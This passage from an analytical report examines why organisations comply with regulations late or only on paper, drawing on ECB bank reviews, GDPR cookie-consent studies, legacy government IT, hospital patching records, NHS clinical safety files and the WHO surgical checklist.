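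A year later, the banks' average overall score was the best since 2016, but their score for risk data had not improved, according to the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP*, its yearly review of 105 banks. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) called progress in this area "slow" and listed weaknesses in governance, IT systems and the accuracy of the data, much the same weaknesses that the Basel principles were meant to correct. In January 2026 the ECB said it would make sure banks met their deadlines for fixing them.

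The ECB got quicker results with another requirement. In 2022 almost 80 percent of its banks had only basic practices for managing climate-related risks, or none. The ECB gave them interim deadlines in 2023 and a final one at the end of 2024, and by late 2025 it reported that the number of banks without the basic elements had fallen sharply. The interim deadlines may have helped, but this does not show that they would have worked as well for risk data. A bank passes the first stage on climate risk by setting up practices it did not have before, whereas improving risk data can mean replacing systems it uses every day.

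### The GDPR: a deadline that held

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations collect and use personal data, is a useful comparison because it was binding from the start, carried large fines and applied on the day the legislators had chosen. The EU adopted it in April 2016, published it on 4 May and applied it from 25 May 2018. The legal lag was 751 days, the same as the AI Act's original lag for hiring and credit systems.

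Many organisations were not ready. In a spring 2018 survey by the Ponemon Institute for the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, about half of companies expected to comply by the deadline, and 40 percent expected to comply only afterwards. Many data protection authorities were not ready either. Of the 24 that answered questions from Reuters that May, 17 said they lacked the money or the legal powers to do their new job.

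As with the banks, firms took longer to comply than they had expected. In a 2018 survey by the consultancy Capgemini, 78 percent of firms expected to be prepared by the deadline. In 2019, more than a year after the deadline, Capgemini reported that 28 percent of the firms it surveyed considered themselves compliant. The size of the gap is uncertain, because "prepared" is a looser word than "compliant" and Capgemini sells advice on the subject.

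No one has assessed compliance with the GDPR the way supervisors assessed the 31 banks. The regulation covers millions of organisations, from hospitals to sports clubs, and authorities mostly investigate after a complaint or a data breach. There is therefore no single compliance lag to measure. Researchers can instead observe one visible practice across many websites, and they have mostly chosen cookie banners. A separate EU law requires websites to get a visitor's consent before storing cookies they do not strictly need, such as those that track people for advertising. Under the GDPR, consent counts only if the visitor actively agrees and has a real choice.

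Martin Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, followed 6,579 popular websites in all 28 countries then in the EU from December 2017 to October 2018. By the end of May, 62 percent displayed a cookie notice, up from 46 percent in January, and nearly three-quarters of the sites that already had a privacy policy had updated it close to the deadline. After May the changes slowed noticeably. A deadline that isn't postponed can produce a burst of activity, at least where the work is adding a notice or rewriting a text.

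*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, tested consent notices against the legal standard. It examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five most common consent tools, and applied three minimal conditions: the visitor had to agree by a deliberate act, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. About 20 months after the GDPR began to apply, only 11.8 percent of the sites met all three.

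*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula et al., 2024) tested whether websites respect a user's refusal of cookies. The researchers built software that opened cookie notices on 97,000 websites popular in the EU, refused consent where it could, and recorded which cookies each site then set. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4 percent probably collected data anyway. The software had to infer each cookie's purpose, so some of these cases will be mistakes, though most are unlikely to be.

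The three studies looked at different sites and applied different tests, so they do not form a trend. But they resemble the Basel ratings in one way. Most websites passed the easiest test, whether a notice exists, within days of the application date, but six years later most failed the hardest, whether the site stops tracking people who refuse. Cookie banners are also a small part of the GDPR, and a company that treats them carelessly may still guard its customer records well. Organisations do report many data breaches, with a January 2026 survey by the law firm DLA Piper counting an average of 443 notifications a day across Europe. That was up 22 percent in a year, though the rise could come from more breaches as well as from more honest reporting.

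GDPR enforcement took years to build up. By DLA Piper's count, authorities imposed about €114 million in fines in the first 20 months, and nearly half of that was a single French fine on Google. In the year to January 2022 they imposed about €1.1 billion. The largest fine so far, €1.2 billion against Meta, came in May 2023, five years after the regulation began to apply. Fines came to about €1.2 billion in both 2024 and 2025, bringing the total since 2018 to €7.1 billion.

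Individual cases could be very slow. On 25 May 2018, the first day the GDPR applied, the privacy group noyb filed complaints that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept the processing of their data. The Irish authority announced in January 2023, more than four and a half years later, that the company had not complied and would be fined €390 million.

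## Legacy systems and other causes of delay

Weak enforcement cannot fully explain late compliance, because most of the largest banks were late even though supervisors had watched them closely for years. The Basel Committee partly blamed legacy systems. Many kinds of organisations give the same explanation, and it is often true, but it is also convenient because outsiders can rarely check the old systems themselves.

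### Old systems and legacy systems

A legacy system is an older system still in use that is hard to alter, replace or connect to newer ones. The *State of digital government review* (2025), a survey of public bodies by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives the government's definition. A system counts as legacy if it is built on an end-of-life product, its supplier has stopped supporting it, nobody can update it, it has become too expensive to keep, or it is too risky for some other reason. Age is not one of these criteria, and although it makes a system more likely to be hard to change, it does not cause delay by itself.

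A system can be old and still have vendor support. *Information Technology* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the 11 US federal systems most in need of replacement. One at the Treasury is 59 years old and runs on hardware and software that vendors still support, while a 23-year-old system at the Department of the Interior does not.

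Four properties of a legacy system affect delay more than its age does, and one is undocumented behaviour. Suppose a benefits agency has to encrypt claimants' bank details in a payment program from 1985. Over forty years, programmers have added exceptions, such as for widows or people who moved abroad, and documented few of them. Before the agency can change how the program stores account numbers, it has to find every place the program uses them, partly by trial and error.

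Other systems may also depend on the program. If the call centre and the fraud team read account numbers from the same file, their software has to change on the same weekend. Britain's tax authority needs extra software to share data from its systems written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. People can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but caseworkers then retype the information into several legacy systems.

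The people who understood the system may have retired. Both Treasury systems on GAO's list use COBOL and assembly code, which fewer and fewer people know how to maintain.

Finally, stopping a system to replace it may be too disruptive. According to *Digital transformation in government* (2023), a report by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, every front-line police force in the country still relied on the Police National Computer, introduced in 1974. Engineers cannot switch off a criminal records database for a month to rebuild it, so they have to build the replacement alongside it and move the records across while officers are still using them.

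A newer program can delay a new rule for longer than an old one if it is harder to change. A five-year-old program could cause years of delay if the contractor who built it has gone out of business and a hospital needs it day and night. A thirty-year-old program would cause little delay if it runs independently of other systems, has a good manual and can go offline every weekend.

### Eleven months for a one-week job

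Few organisations publish records of how long a single change takes. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) uses such records from an Australian state health agency and the multinational company that patched its 1,500 servers. A patch is a small piece of software that closes a security hole. The researchers read more than four years of notes from the two organisations' patching meetings and observed 66 of the meetings.

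On 29 June 2018 the contractor asked for an upgrade of an outdated web browser on some of the servers. The plan allowed one week. By 7 September a price quote was waiting for approval from the agency's medical records team. On 19 October the team's approval was still unconfirmed, and the contractor had yet to supply a list of the servers that needed the upgrade. The task closed on 23 May 2019, almost 11 months after it began.

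Other entries in the notes show what can go wrong at each step:

| Step | Planned to finish | What held it up |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the patch and download it | 2 days after release | Vendors released patches late |
| Scan the servers and set priorities | End of week 1 | Teams waited for scan reports and up-to-date server details |
| Test | End of week 2 | Some systems had no test environment |
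| Install | End of week 4 | Hospitals had to agree to downtime; managers froze all changes |
| Check that it worked | Next monthly cycle | Faults appeared later, or took weeks of monitoring to rule out |

Fifty-four percent of the delays arose during installation. Most patches take effect only after a server restarts, and a hospital has to agree to the interruption. In May 2019 the team asked to move one server's maintenance slot by a few hours because a backup was slowing the patching. Five weeks later the business side had still not answered. In another case, a ban on changes from 15 November to 3 December pushed a hospital's patches out of their normal slot. When this happened, redoing the schedule took staff 15 to 20 hours a month.

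Of the 189 finished tasks that the researchers could classify, 132 were late, or 70 percent. The average late task had just over three causes. Poor coordination was the most common, at 25 percent of all the causes recorded, followed by late information from colleagues or vendors, at 17 percent. Legacy software delayed some tasks by up to several months, because much of it ran critical medical services that an upgrade could break. Dissanayake and colleagues counted these cases under the complexity of patches, a broader category, so their percentages do not show how much of the total delay came from old systems.

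The notes probably overstate how often routine patches were late, since people tend to discuss a task at a meeting when something has gone wrong. But they may understate how long the late ones took, because the researchers left out 36 tasks that were still open, some of which may have been the slowest. This is the same censoring problem as with the banks.

A new safety requirement can produce hundreds of change requests like the one for the browser, and many of them need the same few people.

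### Waiting for old systems to wear out

Some organisations never alter their old systems to meet a new rule. They make sure that each new system complies and wait for the old ones to reach the end of their lives. If they replace a fixed share *r* of the remaining old systems every year, the share that complies after *t* years is

1 − (1 − r)^t.

| Replaced each year | Half comply after | 90 percent comply after |
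|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 years | 22 years |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 10 years |
| 60% | 9 months | 2.5 years |

The last 40 percentage points take far longer than the first 50, because each year's replacements come from a shrinking stock of old systems.

Since 1 May 2018, every new light vehicle sold in the United States has needed a rear-view camera. By the 2023 model year, nearly all new models had one as standard, but the rule did not apply to cars already on the road. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) estimated that 57 percent of registered vehicles had a camera in 2023. It predicted 76 percent by 2028 and 95 percent by 2040, 22 years after the rule began to apply.

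The share of vehicles without a camera should fall from 43 percent in 2023 to 24 percent in 2028. This means that about 11 percent of the remaining cars without cameras are replaced each year, which is close to the top row of the table. The change would have taken longer if carmakers had not started fitting cameras in 2002, before the rule required them. A forecast based only on new cars would have put full compliance in 2018.

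The model assumes that an old system still in use has the same chance of being replaced every year. If every system instead lasted exactly ten years, half would comply after five years and all after ten. Legacy computer systems probably deviate from the model in the opposite direction, with the last ones taking longer to replace than it predicts, because managers replace the easiest first.

The model also applies wherever a law exempts existing products, as the AI Act largely does. In those cases, how soon the law protects people depends on how quickly new or substantially changed products replace the exempt ones.

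### Seventy approvals

A change can also stall when it is funded and nobody opposes it. In the 1960s the US Economic Development Administration set out to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California, partly by paying for an aircraft hangar and terminal. *The EDA in Oakland* recounts that Congress had provided the money, local leaders seemed to be in favour and there was little open conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. *Implementation*, the classic study of the case (Pressman and Wildavsky 1984, first published in 1973), traced the delay to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character", namely that too many people had to agree and then keep agreeing.

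Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate approvals that the programme needed. If each one had a 99 percent chance and the chances were independent, the programme would get all of them with a probability of

0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49.

At 95 percent each, the probability falls to about 3 percent. On this arithmetic it is surprising that any large programme ever succeeds.

Since many programmes do succeed, something must be wrong with the model. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) concluded that the model's result depended on its assumptions, that nobody had any empirical basis for the probabilities, and that it fitted only one special case. One flaw is that approvals are not independent. Once a bank's chief risk officer has backed a project, the next ten managers are likely to agree. Alexander suggested that successful programmes may even need this kind of dependence between organisations.

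Nor is a refusal usually final. Suppose each approval has a 95 percent chance, and anyone who is refused can revise the request and ask once more with the same odds. The chance of getting through each step rises to 99.75 percent, and the chance of getting all 70 approvals rises from 3 percent to

0.9975⁷⁰ ≈ 0.84.

Second attempts take time, however, so with retries the model is more useful for estimating delay than failure. If 70 approvals take two weeks each and come one after another, the process takes 140 weeks, or 2.7 years, even if everyone says yes the first time. If managers grant them in seven batches of ten, it takes 14 weeks. An organisation can therefore shorten the delay a good deal by asking people at the same time instead of in turn, without changing anyone's mind.

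### What governments know about their old systems

The DSIT review covered 120 British public organisations. It estimated that legacy systems made up 28 percent of central government's systems in 2024, up from 26 percent in 2023. The share ranged from 10 to 60 percent across individual central organisations and from 10 to 70 percent across police forces. Most of these figures are estimates, and about 15 percent of respondents could not give one, so the two-point rise may be noise. But the share does not seem to be falling, which suggests that systems have become legacy systems about as fast as departments have replaced them.

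The American figures cover fewer systems but follow them for longer. In June 2019 GAO named the ten federal legacy systems most in need of modernisation. FedScoop reported that by February 2025, more than five and a half years later, agencies had finished three, at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense. Agencies planned to complete four more within a few years and another two in at least five years, but had no completion date for the last.

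Replacing three of the ten systems in that time is a rate of about 6 percent a year. At that pace, half would be replaced after 11 years, in 2030. Ten systems are too few for a precise estimate, and GAO had picked them because they were the worst. Still, a rule that could take effect only once such systems were replaced would have a practice lag of a decade or more.

For its 2025 review, GAO asked 24 agencies to name their three worst systems each, then scored the 69 they named. Four of the 11 that ranked worst had also appeared in the 2019 review. Seven of the 11 were running with known security weaknesses, and the Environmental Protection Agency could remove the weaknesses in its system only by replacing it. Where agencies had set planned completion dates, these ranged from September 2026 to 2031.

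Old systems survive partly because attempts to replace them often fail, and managers who have seen a few failures have good reason to leave a working system alone. The US Department of Veterans Affairs tried three times between 2001 and 2018 to replace its health records system, according to GAO's *Veterans Affairs* (2024). On its fourth attempt, it began installing a new system in 2020 and announced a halt in 2023. Britain's state savings bank, NS&I, started a modernisation programme in 2020. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *NS&I's transformation programme* (2026), officials rated the programme red two years running, meaning that success appeared unachievable, and it has been undergoing a "reset" since 2024. GAO's *Federal Efforts to Update Old IT Are Years Behind Schedule* examined 16 critical computer projects, most of them meant to replace or modernise legacy systems, and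 found many at high risk of security problems, technical trouble or overspending.

### Money, people and contracts

Every organisation that DSIT profiled said it did not have enough suitable funding for legacy technology. Maintaining a legacy system often costs three to four times as much as maintaining a modern one, and bodies such as NHS England spend 70 to 85 percent of their technology budgets on keeping existing systems running. *Public sector reform will stall without legacy IT overhaul* (Think Digital Partners, 2026) describes a think-tank report that blames governments of every party for investing too little.

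A lack of money only partly explains the delay, though. Of the legacy systems that officials rated most dangerous, 28 percent had no funding for repairs, so most presumably had some. Half of the people DSIT surveyed said organisations frequently moved repair budgets to other work. Britain's driver licensing agency, for example, postponed modernisation to pay for changes in electric vehicle policy.

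The Treasury and the Government Digital Service now monitor departments' spending to stop them diverting funding, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025). Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers, reports that they were due to have tracking of repair money in place by January 2026, but moved the date to May and then to the autumn.

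Extra money also takes time to help if an organisation can't hire the people it needs. In 2019, 22 percent of the British government's recruitment campaigns for digital specialists failed, and by 2024 half did. A government technical architect, who designs how systems fit together, earns about 35 percent less than one in the private sector. At the Australian health agency, difficult work such as legacy upgrades had to wait for the few people with enough experience to do it. NS&I had a programme and a budget, but the Public Accounts Committee found that it "did not have the skills".

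When several teams share a system, it may also be unclear who is responsible for changing it. The Australian notes include tasks that stalled because the person assigned did not know whom to contact about an error. DSIT found that British public sector leaders get little reward for making services more reliable or less risky. If nobody is clearly responsible for a dangerous old system, leaving it unchanged doesn't harm anyone's career either.

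Procurement can delay a change or speed it up. Each of the 209 NHS bodies that provide hospital and other secondary care buys its own infrastructure, so a rule that requires new equipment may lead to 209 negotiations. An organisation that signed a five-year contract the month before the rule came out must also either pay the supplier for a change or wait for the contract to end. But a few suppliers provide most of the systems that English councils use for children's social care and elections. If one of them changes its product, dozens of councils could comply at once without doing much themselves.

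Unclear rules also delay organisations, as the AI Act's missing standards did. Such rules mostly delay careful firms, because careless ones can pick a convenient interpretation and start.

### When waiting pays

An organisation with the money, staff and authority to comply may still decide to wait. Suppose the work would cost £10 million and the organisation borrows at 6 percent. Putting the work off for a year saves £600,000 in interest. If there is a 20 percent chance that a regulator will catch the organisation that year and fine it £2 million, the expected fine is

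0.2 × £2 million = £400,000,

so it pays to wait. If the chance of being caught is 50 percent, the expected fine rises to £1 million and it pays to comply. But if the organisation also believes there is an even chance that legislators will postpone the deadline by a year, the expected fine halves to £500,000, and waiting is cheaper again. The people whom the rule would have protected don't appear anywhere in this calculation.

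Legacy systems make the work more expensive, which makes delay more attractive. If the work costs £30 million, delaying it by a year saves £1.8 million. An organisation with a difficult old system may therefore be late both because the work is hard and because waiting saves money, but tell its regulator only about the difficulty.

Managers' past experience also affects the decision. The National Audit Office counted 11 British government digital strategies in 25 years, all of which addressed legacy systems, so a manager who ignored one could expect another in a little over two years.

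### Cannot or will not?

Research on how policies are carried out has long treated willingness and ability as separate causes of success or failure. *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation* (Najam, 1995) reviews several decades of this research and lists five factors: the content of the policy, the institutions it passes through, the commitment of the people who carry it out, their capacity, and the support or opposition of those it affects. A legacy system reduces capacity. From the outside, the resulting delay looks much like a lack of commitment, but there are ways to tell the two apart.

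The most useful way to tell whether an old system is causing a delay is to look at the parts of the requirement that don't involve it. A willing organisation with a bad payment program will still have trained its staff and named someone responsible, and the systems it bought last year will comply. If those parts are late as well, the payment program is not the main problem. Banks' average ratings for governance slipped between the end of 2018 and 2022. Boards can oversee projects without replacing old systems, so legacy systems cannot explain everything that went wrong at the banks.

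It also helps to check how quickly the organisation changes the same system for other reasons. If a retailer can change its old checkout software in a week for a sales promotion, it will struggle to explain why a security change to the same software needs two years. The Australian health agency's policy set deadlines by urgency, with the most critical patches to be installed within 48 hours and less urgent ones allowed to wait for the next monthly cycle.

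Missing plans are another sign that old code is not the only cause of delay, because agencies can write a plan without changing the code. GAO checks whether a plan includes dates, a description of the work, and a decision about what will happen to the old system. Agencies had plans with all of these for only three of the 11 most critical US systems. For seven of the other eight, work was reportedly under way without a complete plan. Almost ten years earlier, GAO had recommended that the White House budget office direct agencies to identify the systems that needed replacing, but the office had not done so. GAO then suggested that Congress require plans by law, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

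A British dispute in 2026 is harder to judge. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee wanted DSIT to identify, within six months, the legacy systems that most needed attention. DSIT rejected that timetable but promised a list by the end of March. In April the committee argued that the department already knew enough to set priorities (Beyond the Vote, 2026). DSIT replied on 21 May that it could not produce a ranked list for the whole of government. *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (Beyond the Vote, 2026) summarises its reasons: the 2024 data were out of date and left out the NHS, the police and local councils, and the severity scores were a poor guide to which systems wasted the most money.

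DSIT could not fully rank the systems from a partial list, and in *Government services* the Public Accounts Committee had itself called legacy systems an obstacle to collecting data. But officials had already rated some central government systems as both likely to fail and dangerous if they did, and DSIT could have started with those. Poor records were more of an obstacle than old code, and they are easier to fix. The Government Digital Service's *Understanding our digital systems* set July 2026 as the date for stronger record-keeping standards.

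An organisation that cannot yet fix a system can usually still reduce the danger. The Australian teams worked out temporary protections for servers awaiting a major legacy upgrade. A hospital might disconnect an old scanner from the internet, or a bank might have staff check by hand the figures its software gets wrong. If an organisation has taken no such steps, its claim that the old system left it no choice is much less believable.

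These tests show an organisation's situation only at the time they are applied, and an earlier lack of will can become a real lack of capacity. When managers repeatedly spend the repair budget on other things, the system ages, more software comes to depend on it, and its programmers retire. After ten years, the organisation may be right that it can't comply quickly. A forecaster then has to allow for the full repair time, whoever is to blame, but a regulator deciding on a fine has reason to ask why the organisation didn't make the repairs earlier.

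## Compliance on paper and changed practice

An organisation that needs ten years to replace a legacy system can still comply on paper within a few months by writing a policy, appointing a responsible officer and filling in the forms. If the assessor reads only documents, compliance will look quick even though practice has not yet changed.

### Why organisations adopt rules they don't follow

The classic explanation comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977). In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, job titles, policies and goals) from what people there do all day. They argued that organisations often adopt formal structure because society expects it of them, whereas most theorists of the time assumed it existed to coordinate the work. A company with a safety department looks responsible, finds it easier to attract support and is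 harder to accuse of negligence, whether or not the department makes anything safer.

General rules also tend to fit particular jobs badly. A government curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in a given classroom. Strict enforcement would make the lessons worse, but the school would lose its standing if the head teacher openly dropped the curriculum. The easiest solution is to keep it on paper and let teachers teach as they see fit. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. They predicted that such organisations would keep inspection to a minimum, because close inspection would expose the decoupling. They also thought that accrediting agencies and government bodies help to sustain it, because they often find it simpler to accept credentials at face value than to check the work.

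Decoupling is not always dishonest. In Meyer and Rowan's account, staff often work hard behind the official structure to get good results. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice for different reasons. Where local offices responded without central coordination, some gaps were intentional and others emerged unintentionally.

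Meyer and Rowan expected the widest gaps between formal rules and actual practice where outsiders cannot easily judge the results. It is harder, for example, for parents to judge how much a school has taught than for customers to judge a bakery's bread. Safety is usually hard to judge too, because nobody can observe the accidents that were prevented.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how organisations respond to vague laws. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not clearly define it (Talking About Organizations, *Organizations and Law*, summarising Edelman's 1992 article), so employers had to decide what compliance meant. They wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that many of these measures were largely symbolic and left long-standing patterns of discrimination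 in place.

Judges then began to accept the measures as evidence. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such policies and procedures that an employer had not discriminated. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges did this without asking whether the measures worked, though some of those employers may just have had stronger cases. None of the statutes explicitly required these measures. Employers had come up with a sign of compliance that was easy to produce, and the courts gradually adopted it as a test.

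### Two gaps and how to test for them

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that research on decoupling had concentrated on organisations that don't follow their own policies. They thought a different problem had become more common and more serious, where people do follow the policy but it doesn't achieve its purpose. Hand-washing in a hospital can illustrate both:

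| Gap | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Between policy and practice | The hospital has a hand-washing policy, but staff don't wash their hands | Watch the work, preferably unannounced |
| Between means and ends | Staff wash their hands, but with a soap that doesn't kill the germ | Confirm that they wash, then compare infections with those on similar wards that don't use the soap |

Paper compliance refers only to the gap between policy and practice. A hospital that adopts the wrong soap has changed its practice, so its practice lag is over, but its patients are no safer. Following a rule reduces risk only if the rule works, so a forecast of when people will start to follow it is not always a forecast of lower risk.

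If infections don't fall, the soap may be wrong, or it may be fine and staff may not be washing their hands. Nobody can tell which without watching the staff.

According to Bromley and Powell, organisations that monitor activities without knowing whether those activities work tend to grow more complicated, keep reforming themselves and divert resources from their main goals. Such an organisation can appear to be doing a lot about safety.

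### Missing safety files in England's health service

Hospitals in England use software for tasks such as prescribing drugs, showing test results and deciding which patients to see first. A fault can send a referral to the wrong place or miscalculate a patient's risk of a heart attack. Two national standards are meant to catch such faults. DCB0129 requires the maker of a digital tool to assess the clinical risks of its design. DCB0160 requires each organisation that uses the tool to assess the risks in its own setting. Each assessment produces a written safety case. If fifty hospitals use the same product, they can share the maker's assessment, but each hospital must also do its own.

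Early versions of the standards appeared in 2009. According to Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), the assessments have been a legal requirement since 2012. A health service organisation must not buy a tool without the maker's assessment, or use it without completing its own. But no central body monitors compliance, so for more than a decade nobody knew how many organisations complied.

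In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 organisations, consisting of hospital and other care trusts, ambulance trusts and the regional boards that plan services. Of these, 204 replied, and 178 gave a number of tools in use. The total was 14,747, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Not all of them could say which tools had safety files, so the results rest on smaller groups:

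| Measure | Result | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Tools with both files, in the median organisation | 25.6% | 147 organisations |
| Tools with both files, all organisations together | 17.3% | 9,292 tools |
| Tools with only the maker's file | 8.7% | 8,560 tools |
| Tools with only the user's file | 4.6% | 9,014 tools |
| Tools with neither file | 70.1% | 8,536 tools |

The share of all tools with both files is lower than the median organisation's share because organisations with many tools tended to do worse. The widely quoted figure of more than 10,000 unassured tools, which also appears in Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*, is an extrapolation to all 14,747 tools, whereas the organisations reported 5,982.

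Thirteen of the 204 organisations reported both files for every tool, and the largest of these had 50 tools. Sixteen had no fully assured tools.

England has had the law, the standards and the trained safety officers for years, yet most of the tools in the survey had no documented safety assessment. This is a gap between policy and practice across the whole system, but the tools without a safety file aren't cases of paper compliance, because the paper is missing too. Some of the 17.3 percent with a documented assessment may comply only on paper. Oskrochi and colleagues did not check the quality of the files, and they note that some safety cases are barely altered templates, copies from another hospital, or documents that nobody updated after the software changed. The share of tools that someone has properly assessed is therefore probably below 17.3 percent, unless many organisations did the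 work and lost the records.

### Why the files are missing

Some organisations explained their practices in their replies. One didn't ask suppliers for the maker's file when it bought software because, it said, suppliers "should provide this by default". Another reviewed its legacy systems only after a serious incident or when developers changed them. A third started its safety process in 2022, ten years after the date Oskrochi and colleagues give for the legal duty, and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. In that organisation, the assessments will spread as fast as it replaces or upgrades its software, much as rear-view cameras spread through the stock of American cars.

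A follow-up study in *BMJ Innovations*, which BMJ Group summarised in August 2026, analysed these comments along with unpublished staffing figures. Its totals are slightly different, at 211 replies and 14,848 tools. The researchers identified four causes that reinforced one another: poor understanding of the standards, weak oversight, assessment processes that didn't work, and the treatment of the safety officer's role as an addition to another job. Trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average, which probably overstates the time the officers had for the role. Eleven organisations had given the role to a senior leader, such as the chief nurse.

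The average trust in the 2025 study, excluding ambulance services, had 107 tools, or about 82 for each full-time officer. If a proper assessment took one officer one week, clearing a backlog of 82 would take nearly two working years, assuming the trust bought nothing new and no existing tool changed. Ben Jeeves, who chairs a council of safety officers, told Digital Health News that the gap would remain if the number of tools grew faster than the number of people to assess them.

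Meyer and Rowan's prediction about inspection also fits this case fairly well. No national body had been collecting the figures, and some organisations could not or would not supply them. Thirty-six claimed legal exemptions from all or part of the request, and 13 of these gave at least some answers when the researchers challenged them. Several said finding the information would cost too much, or that they had no central register of clinical systems, without which a hospital can hardly know which tools it has assessed.

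### Does a missing file mean an unsafe tool?

Practitioners have disputed the more alarming readings of the study. Pavard (2026), in *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance*, written for the consultancy 8fold Governance, agrees that organisations apply the standards inconsistently but calls non-compliance "a data point, not a diagnosis". A maker may have done its assessment without the hospital asking for a copy. Staff who have used an old system for many years may already know its risks, in which case writing a safety case now would add little but paperwork. Compliance work also takes clinicians away from patients, often to repeat what colleagues at another hospital have already written.

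The scope of the standards is also in dispute. The original text covers any product that provides electronic information for health or social care purposes. Later guidance narrows this to tools that influence the "real-time or near-real-time direct care" of patients. Pavard notes that "real-time" means something different in an ambulance than in a clinic for long-term conditions. Trusts reported between three and 1,115 tools, and one organisation counted only its five core patient-record systems. A hospital that reads the scope narrowly has fewer duties even if its software stays the same, and a company might similarly relabel an AI system to escape an AI rule.

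The true compliance rate could be higher or lower than 17.3 percent, depending on which reading of the scope is right. Under the narrow reading, some of the tools without files never needed one, so the rate would be higher. Under the broad reading, many organisations left out tools that should have counted, and those tools probably have no files either, so the rate would be lower.

Oskrochi and colleagues reply to the argument about old systems with examples of faults that stayed hidden for years. An error in the national breast-screening system went undiscovered or uncorrected for nine years and affected 122,000 women. A fault in a widely used calculator of heart risk lasted seven years and affected more than 260,000 patients. These cases show that a long record of apparently normal use is weak evidence of safety, but not that a safety file would have caught the faults.

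Two of the four researchers on the 2025 study do paid work on clinical safety, and Pavard's firm prepares safety documents for suppliers, so both sides earn money in this field. A comparison of harm from similar tools with and without proper assessments would settle the argument, but neither side offers one. For now, the study is good evidence that a legal duty can go largely unmet for more than a decade when nobody monitors compliance, and much weaker evidence about how many patients non-compliance has harmed.

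### A surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in 101

Researchers have measured harm directly for the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms, for example, who the patient is, where the surgeon will cut and whether the patient needs antibiotics. The checklist takes a few minutes.

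Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced it at eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. The death rate after surgery fell by almost half. Health authorities in many countries then promoted or required the checklist, and from July 2010 Ontario made its hospitals publish how often they used it. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before and the three months after each of 101 hospitals adopted one:

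| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Operations | 7,688 | 215,711 |
| Introduction | Study teams trained staff on site | Hospitals ran their own programmes |
| Source of data | Data collectors at each hospital | Administrative health records |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

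The fall in deaths in Ontario was small enough to be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. A modest benefit is therefore still possible, but an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals is very unlikely.

Neither study had a control group of hospitals that went without the checklist over the same months, so other changes could have influenced both results. The eight hospitals also knew researchers were watching them. Much of their improvement came from the four sites in poorer countries. At the four richer sites, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could be due to chance. Ontario's hospitals started with a low death rate and may already have been doing most of the steps, which would have left less for the checklist to prevent.

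A simpler explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams didn't really use the checklist. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued this in an editorial published alongside the Ontario study. The hospitals had reported using the checklist in more than 90 percent of operations, but Urbach and colleagues did not observe the operations. Such reports can be badly wrong. For *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas. The hospital's records showed that teams had always completed the part of the checklist meant for before the first cut, but on average the teams carried out about four of that part's 13 steps.

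A rough calculation shows how much non-use it would take to explain the Ontario result. Suppose the checklist cuts deaths by 47 percent when a team really uses it, as the eight-hospital figures suggest, and does nothing otherwise. The death rate in Ontario fell by about 8.5 percent, so the share of operations with real use would be

8.5 ÷ 47 ≈ 18 percent.

If the true effect is a reduction of one third, as at the richer sites, the share rises to about 25 percent. Both figures are far below the 90 percent that hospitals reported. They are very uncertain, because the Ontario data are also compatible with no effect, but they don't seem absurd given the Texas observations.

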